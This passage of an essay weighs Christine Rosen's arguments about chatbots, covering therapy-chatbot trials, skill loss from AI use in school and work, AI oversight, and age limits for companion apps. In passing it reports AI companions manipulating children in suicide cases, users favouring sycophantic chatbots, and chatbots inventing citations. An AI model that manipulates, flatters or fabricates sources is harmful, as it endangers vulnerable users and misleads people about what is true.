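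Many users also choose the chatbot for themselves. Abhigna Yerabati told WBUR (2025) about asking ChatGPT to act as a best friend "like the one I have never had before" and naming it Bhumi. Yerabati worried about sharing so much personal data, then decided, "Might as well get some help", and started with two or three hours of texting. Yerabati described lacking a friend, and nobody had assigned Yerabati a chatbot in place of a therapist.

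### When the alternative is no care

For many people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no therapy at all, rather than the therapist Rosen compares it with. Psychiatric Times reports that 137 million Americans lived in areas with an official shortage of mental health professionals in December 2025. In such places, even Rosen's well-insured patient may struggle to find an available therapist.

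The first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI made just this comparison. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot, a text chatbot built at Dartmouth, and put the others on a waiting list. After four weeks, depressed participants' scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by about 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list. Anxiety and worries about weight also improved more with the chatbot.

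Participants said they could trust Therabot about as much as a professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), though nobody in the trial had a human therapist to compare it with. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports the researchers' view that Therabot succeeded partly because it was available at any hour. Even well-insured patients cannot get that availability from a weekly therapist.

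Therabot did better than a waiting list, which is the right comparison for testing whether a chatbot beats having no treatment. That comparison is a weak test of whether a chatbot is as good as a therapist, because people on a waiting list get no attention at all. Staff also read the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed to be at risk or the chatbot had replied badly, and an insurer that wanted to save money might not pay for that supervision.

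The broader evidence is more mixed. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (2026) pools trials of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which trains people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Across ten studies with 1,301 participants, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations relative to control groups, a modest benefit, though results varied considerably between studies. Across eight studies with 1,161 participants, the chatbots had practically no effect on anxiety.

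The Column's *Throwing the Poor Crumbs Isn’t “Increasing Access”* rejects the comparison between chatbot therapy and no care. It argues that a system that prices people out of care and then gives them a shoddy substitute shouldn't call this better access. That is a good criticism of the system, but it does little for someone who is depressed now. Whether the chatbot improves access depends on what it replaces. If Rosen's poorer patient would otherwise have waited, Therabot narrows the gap between the two patients. If the insurer used to pay for a therapist and stops because a chatbot costs less, the gap widens, even though the chatbot works just as well. A trial can't show whether insurers will do this.

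### Chatbots against human therapists

Several trials in 2026 did compare AI with human-led care. In the largest, Anat Shoshani and colleagues assigned 995 university students in psychological distress to a conversational AI, group therapy or a waiting list. After twelve weeks the AI had reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy, and the effects on depression were similar, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. But the AI's advantage over the waiting list was 2.15 points, so group therapy had evidently done no more for these students' anxiety than waiting did. This makes the result weaker evidence against Rosen than it first appears. The investigators thought AI best suited as "an adjunct or early intervention tool", as quoted in Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young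 adults*.

In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) studied 263 adults receiving CBT online. Some got feedback written by a human, and others got feedback written by an AI and checked by a psychologist. The researchers told participants which kind they were getting, but sometimes this was false. According to Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), participants expected to improve more with a human, but their social anxiety fell almost as much with AI. Because a psychologist checked the AI's feedback, the study tested a therapist with an AI assistant more than an AI alone. That may be closer to what health systems will do, since one psychologist could look after many more patients that way.

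A trial in *Nature Medicine* was more favourable to AI. Limbic, a British company that makes mental health AI, had 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety each take part in one text-based CBT session, and its system outperformed licensed therapists, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026). But Limbic designed the trial, and a high score for one session doesn't show that a patient has recovered. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, describes research that scored chatbots on the scale used for human therapists. Contrary to what people generally expect of a machine, the chatbots did very well on empathy but struggled to fit CBT techniques to each person.

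None of these trials matches Rosen's example, in which one patient sees the same therapist every week and the other has only a chatbot. She could still be right that the first patient will probably do better. But that claim now needs its own evidence, because researchers who have tested the assumption that a human must do better have found little support for it.

A defender of Rosen might say that the trials measure the wrong thing. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* includes the argument that therapists try to build "an inner capacity for relationship, empathy, and resiliency", which matters more than whether a patient leaves the session less lonely. This argument applies Rosen's case for friction to therapy. A questionnaire after four or twelve weeks could easily miss growth in that capacity, and detecting it would take years of following patients and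 their relationships. But much human therapy is also short and aimed at symptoms, and Rosen's own claim was about getting better sooner.

Even if a chatbot proved as effective as a weekly therapist, Rosen would still object to the two tiers, because she thinks people owe one another attention regardless of questionnaire results. Taking the chatbot away would not give the poorer patient a therapist, though, so her objection is a case for paying for more therapists. The Stockholm trial suggests one reason to take it seriously, which is that patients expected less from AI. Somebody sent to a chatbot because of their insurance may well feel that they have been given second best, even while they recover. People who find therapists intimidating, some of whom have excellent insurance, might feel the opposite.

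## Outsourced judgment, lost skills and the limits she proposes

A chatbot that does a job as well as a person can still leave its user less able to do that job. In a 2023 interview, Dan Senor asked Rosen whether autocorrect and digital maps had also taken skills away from people. "Yes, they all do," she replied, according to Ark Media's transcript, but she thought some of those skills were worth giving up.

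### Maps and faces

Rosen learned to navigate with paper maps. On a road trip in graduate school, she and her companions got lost all the time, spread the map on the hood and asked strangers where they were. She remembers the trip as wonderful and sometimes scary, and thinks asking the way taught her about the places she passed through. She says GPS is safer and more efficient, but that its users don't know where they are going or how they are getting there. She uses it whenever she travels and considers the trade-off worthwhile. She also makes her children find the route on a paper map when they drive to Maine each summer, in case the GPS fails.

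She would not make the same trade for the ability to read other people's feelings, which she believes was already declining before chatbots became convincing. She didn't explain why the two cases differ, but one plausible reason is that a driver who can't read a map is fine as long as the phone works, while someone who misreads a friend's face may hurt the friend and never find out.

There is some evidence that both skills depend on practice. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported in 2020 that, among 50 drivers, those who had relied more on GPS had worse spatial memory when navigating without it. The researchers retested only 13 of them three years later, but the heavier GPS users in that group had declined more. In 2014, Yalda Uhls and colleagues compared 51 preteens who spent five days at an outdoor camp without screens with 54 from the same school who carried on as usual. The campers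 improved more at reading emotions in photographs and videos. That fits Rosen's view, though such quick improvement suggests the skill had not been lost. The wider research is also more mixed than she implies, and some of it suggests that social media may increase empathy (Education Next, 2025).

Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out that training on a mental task improves performance on that task but does little for broader abilities. If the same holds in reverse, people who stop practising a skill should lose that skill and little else. A review that PsyPost describes similarly concludes that AI can erode specific learned skills but probably has less effect on basic cognitive abilities.

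Rosen describes reading faces both as something humans evolved to do and as something employers now have to teach. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a basic ability should be fairly resilient. Reading faces may be partly innate and partly learned. Babies respond to faces without lessons, but a diplomat who can tell when the other side is bluffing has presumably had practice, and people could plausibly lose that practised skill.

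### Handwriting and fake footnotes

Rosen told Senor that students who take lecture notes by hand remember more than those who type. Handwriting is too slow to produce a transcript, so students have to summarise in their heads. She was probably thinking of experiments that Pam Mueller and Daniel Oppenheimer published in 2014, in which students with laptops copied more of a lecture word for word and did worse on questions about its concepts.

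Later researchers have had trouble repeating that result. In 2021, Heather Urry and colleagues reran the first of the experiments with 142 participants. The laptop users again copied more, but they did about as well on the quiz as those who wrote by hand, and pooling eight similar studies showed the same pattern. In 2024, Abraham Flanigan and colleagues pooled 24 studies and found that students who took and reviewed handwritten notes did about a quarter of a standard deviation better than those who typed. Handwriting may well have a modest advantage, but some of it could come from having better notes to study rather than from the summarising that Rosen credits. None of these experiments tested what happens when a chatbot summarises the lecture and the student skips that step altogether.

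She also worried that students would mistake plausible text for true text. She said ChatGPT could write a scientific article with perfect-looking citations, some of them fake. She imagined a high school biology student who learns something slightly wrong from a chatbot's summary and is still building on it in medical school. She tries to talk students out of the idea that all knowledge is online, because much of it remains in old books and undigitised archives.

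Chatbots commonly invented footnotes in 2023. Current ones invent sources less often because they can search the web and link to what they find. But people have less reason to check a chatbot that is usually right, so its remaining errors may be harder to catch. TIME (2026) reports research in which people were overconfident about the quality of their AI-assisted work, while those who relied on AI uncritically felt less sure of their own thinking. Both tendencies make people less likely to notice a mistake.

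### Tyler Cowen's classroom

Rosen had come on the podcast to answer Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. According to Senor, Cowen thought that homework was already over and that students would do their real learning in class. Rosen agreed with some of this. She saw losses, but she liked the idea that schools might have to bring back handwritten exams.

Cowen proposed on the podcast EconTalk in February 2026 that universities devote a third of course time to using AI (Hoover Institution, 2026). He doesn't think this would push out much else, because students who learn to question an AI about the *Odyssey* also learn about the *Odyssey*. In his own course on the history of economic thought, students have to write with AI, and he holds their papers to a higher standard. He also had them learn one economic model from an AI before he taught it himself, so they could privately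 compare its teaching with his.

But Cowen also wants students to learn to write without AI, mostly because "writing is a great path to thinking". To deter cheating, he would have them do two or three percent of their work under supervision in a locked room, and call in anyone whose work there was much worse than what they handed in. He and Rosen agree that students need to practise unaided. Cowen thinks a few supervised tests would get them to do it, whereas Rosen worries more about the habits they form the rest of the time.

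Two experiments give some support to her worry. In the first, published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey who were practising maths. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent lower on a later exam that no one could use the chatbot for. A third group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They scored 127 percent higher on the practice problems than the students without AI, and about the same on the exam.

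In early 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a trial at Anthropic with 52 software developers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without. The developers with AI were not significantly faster. Those who asked the AI to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

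Both trials suggest that the harm depends on whether AI does the work or helps the learner do it. This seems to support Cowen, who wants to teach students to use AI well. But he told EconTalk that few products that hold back answers or talk students through the steps would succeed, because people would stick with the basic model they were used to. If he is right, many students will use the kind of chatbot that harmed students' learning in the Turkish trial.

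These experiments involved skills that people were still learning, so they fit Rosen's fears for children better than her story about GPS, in which adults lose a skill they already have. Neither tested social skills. TIME points out that researchers have no long-term data on AI's effects, and that new systems appear faster than anyone can study them. It also reports a study by Anthropic in which students, teachers and academics often said that AI helped them learn but that they worried about their minds wasting away. Tradespeople also said they learned from AI but rarely mentioned this worry, perhaps because they still have to do the physical work themselves after asking a chatbot for help.

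### "Offloading Ourselves"

AEI launched its Council on AI Ethics in February 2026. At the launch, M. Anthony Mills, who leads the council, said it would aim to balance "innovation with prudence, freedom with responsibility", according to Catholic World Report's *Council on AI ethics formed to balance innovation with human dignity* (2026). Rosen is one of its 19 members, but Boyd wrote the founding document, with contributions from Bill Drexel and Matt Elmore. In The Hastings Center's *Don’t Settle for Plastic Flowers*, Nancy Berlinger, a bioethics researcher who commented on a draft of the document, describes its five starting assumptions as a consensus among the members. One assumption is that habits are important in moral life, an idea close to the centre of Rosen's argument.

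Boyd thinks people should have a better idea of who they are and who they hope to become before asking what to do about AI, the question most ethics committees ask. According to Berlinger, the document then considers what happens when people hand over learning, memory, shared understanding, agency and love to machines. It contrasts AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with the human work of learning to think like a scientist. Rosen makes much the same distinction, welcoming AI in biomedical research but worrying about it in a biology class.

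The image of plastic flowers comes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought people could get so used to imitations that a real flower would surprise them. Berlinger says she now feels this surprise when a voice on a customer care line turns out to be human. The idea resembles Robert Michael Pyle's extinction of experience, except that Berlinger can still tell the real thing from the imitation. She is also less troubled than Rosen by simulated empathy, and appreciates that somebody designed an AI to show a virtue "not always evident in human behavior or institutions".

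### Neither a halt nor a free run

In 2023 Rosen rejected both shutting AI down and letting it "run wild". She was most comfortable with its use in biomedicine, where she wanted a human to stay in the loop. Researchers in the field had told her that they couldn't always explain how a system reached its result, but they worked with narrow goals and safeguards. She doubted that others would be so careful, because AI companies had "only one incentive", to get to market first.

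Rosen wanted the industry to adopt standards and oversight boards without shutting out new companies. She thought lawsuits were a good tool when a product harms people, but feared that nobody would be held responsible if a company could blame its algorithm or one of its many contractors. She didn't favor a moratorium, partly because it would let companies that were behind catch up.

Her model was recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms. She said the world had quickly agreed not to use such techniques to alter humanity permanently, but this conflates two histories. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, agreed on safety rules the next year at a conference in Asilomar, California, and then resumed the work. Drug companies now make insulin this way. The broad agreement against permanent changes is about editing human embryos that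 will become children. Asilomar is the better precedent for what Rosen wants because it produced standards rather than a ban, but it began with the kind of pause she is wary of. The biologists also had less money at stake than AI companies, which by her own account had been unable to agree on standards even for social media.

Senor asked whether the United States could slow down without falling behind China. Rosen conceded that if Americans held back, "bad guys in China" probably wouldn't, but she said that China had punished scientists who edited human embryos, so some restraint was possible. She added that the United States still led in much of the technology and could say where it would stop. Her answer is weak for the most powerful AI, because embryo editing never promised China the economic and military advantages that AI does. But competition with China has little bearing on rules for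 children, because no country will lose a technological race by keeping twelve-year-olds off companion apps. China itself has limited under-18s to about three hours of online gaming a week since 2021.

Rosen also proposes a model that doesn't need government. In the Hoover Institution interview, she said, only slightly tongue in cheek, that people should be more like the Amish. When something new arrives, an Amish community discusses how it will affect family life and the home, whether it will bring in values that undermine their own, and whether they need it or just want it. Rosen tried something similar at home, allowing her twins no screens until they were five and no smartphones until ninth grade. She admits she was lucky, because she often worked from home and the twins could entertain each other. But an Amish church can discipline members who ignore its decision, while most parents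 can only try to persuade other parents.

### Age limits for social media and chatbots

That is partly why Rosen, who generally distrusts federal solutions, supports age limits on social media. Speaking about social media, not chatbots, she told Peter Robinson in 2024 that keeping children off the platforms was a "heavy lift" unless a committed group of parents did it together. She wanted the government to punish companies that let in underage users, just as it would close a shop that sold alcohol to minors.

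*Childhood Can Yet Be Rescued from Social Media* (Rosen, March 2026) calls for "basic guardrails such as age limits, risk-based audits, and privacy protections" for chatbots that children use. Rosen doesn't name an age or say whether the limit should apply to homework helpers as well as companions. She describes the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they aren't human, but doesn't say whether Congress should pass it. She says the burden of proof should be on the companies, and compares trusting them to protect children through parental controls to Little Red Riding Hood trusting the wolf in Grandmother's clothes.

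Her argument about parents acting together is less persuasive for AI companions. A girl can go without a companion app and miss little of her friends' social life, whereas without Instagram she may miss what they are planning. Rosen therefore has to rely more on direct harm, and she cites lawsuits by parents whose children died by suicide after an AI companion manipulated them. She also quotes a Common Sense Media figure that 30 percent of teenagers prefer talking to a chatbot "over, or similarly to, other humans". This combines teenagers who prefer chatbots with those who like both equally, so it is a poor measure of how many have turned away from people.

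The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes both age checks for all users and bans for minors. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that a service can't exclude children without checking adults' ages too, which threatens privacy and anonymity. She expects courts to see many restrictions as violations of free speech, and children to get around them. She also argues that a ban would deprive young people of support at hours when they have nobody else to talk to. She would rather let parents set a "child flag" once on a device to tell apps that the user is underage, and give parents better controls over what a chatbot does.

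Rosen responds to privacy concerns by saying that newer tools can confirm someone's age without storing private information or revealing who they are. Ambrose herself cites a 99.3 percent success rate for face scans of 13- to 17-year-olds by Yoti, an age-estimation company. But Yoti reported that figure for recognising them as under 25, which is much easier than telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. A strict limit at 18 would still wrongly stop many young adults, who would have to prove their age some other way.

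Rosen is more convincing than Ambrose on parental controls, because a flag that parents have to switch on will do least for children whose parents are least attentive. Ambrose makes a stronger point when she complains that many bills don't separate companions from general-purpose chatbots. An early version of one Senate bill, the CHAT Act, would have covered Siri. Rosen's brief call for age limits has the same problem, since her case against artificial friends is no reason to keep a 15-year-old from asking a chatbot about photosynthesis.

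Rosen and Ambrose disagree most about what people's preferences show. Ambrose cites the finding that users prefer sycophantic chatbots even when the advice is bad, and treats it as a reason not to ban the flattery. Rosen sees a child's liking for an AI friend that always agrees as part of the danger.

Age limits could also backfire. In the month after Britain began enforcing age checks under its Online Safety Act, sites that ignored the law gained many British visitors. CSMaP's *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* warns that children might move to foreign chatbots or to models they can run on their own computers, with fewer safeguards. Rosen's article acknowledges that many Australian teenagers have got around that country's social media ban, though platforms there closed more than four million accounts in its first month. She regards the warning that children will move to darker corners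 of the internet as a favourite excuse of the industry. Lobbyists may use it that way, but her objection doesn't address the British evidence.

One compromise is a separate chatbot for minors. OpenAI already moves users it believes to be under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that filters harmful content. This could prevent some of the worst conversations, but a filtered chatbot can still be endlessly patient and ask nothing of the child. Rosen's objection to AI friends would call for something closer to the GUARD Act, or to the proposal in Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), which treats companions as a health risk and would let regulators keep them from minors altogether.
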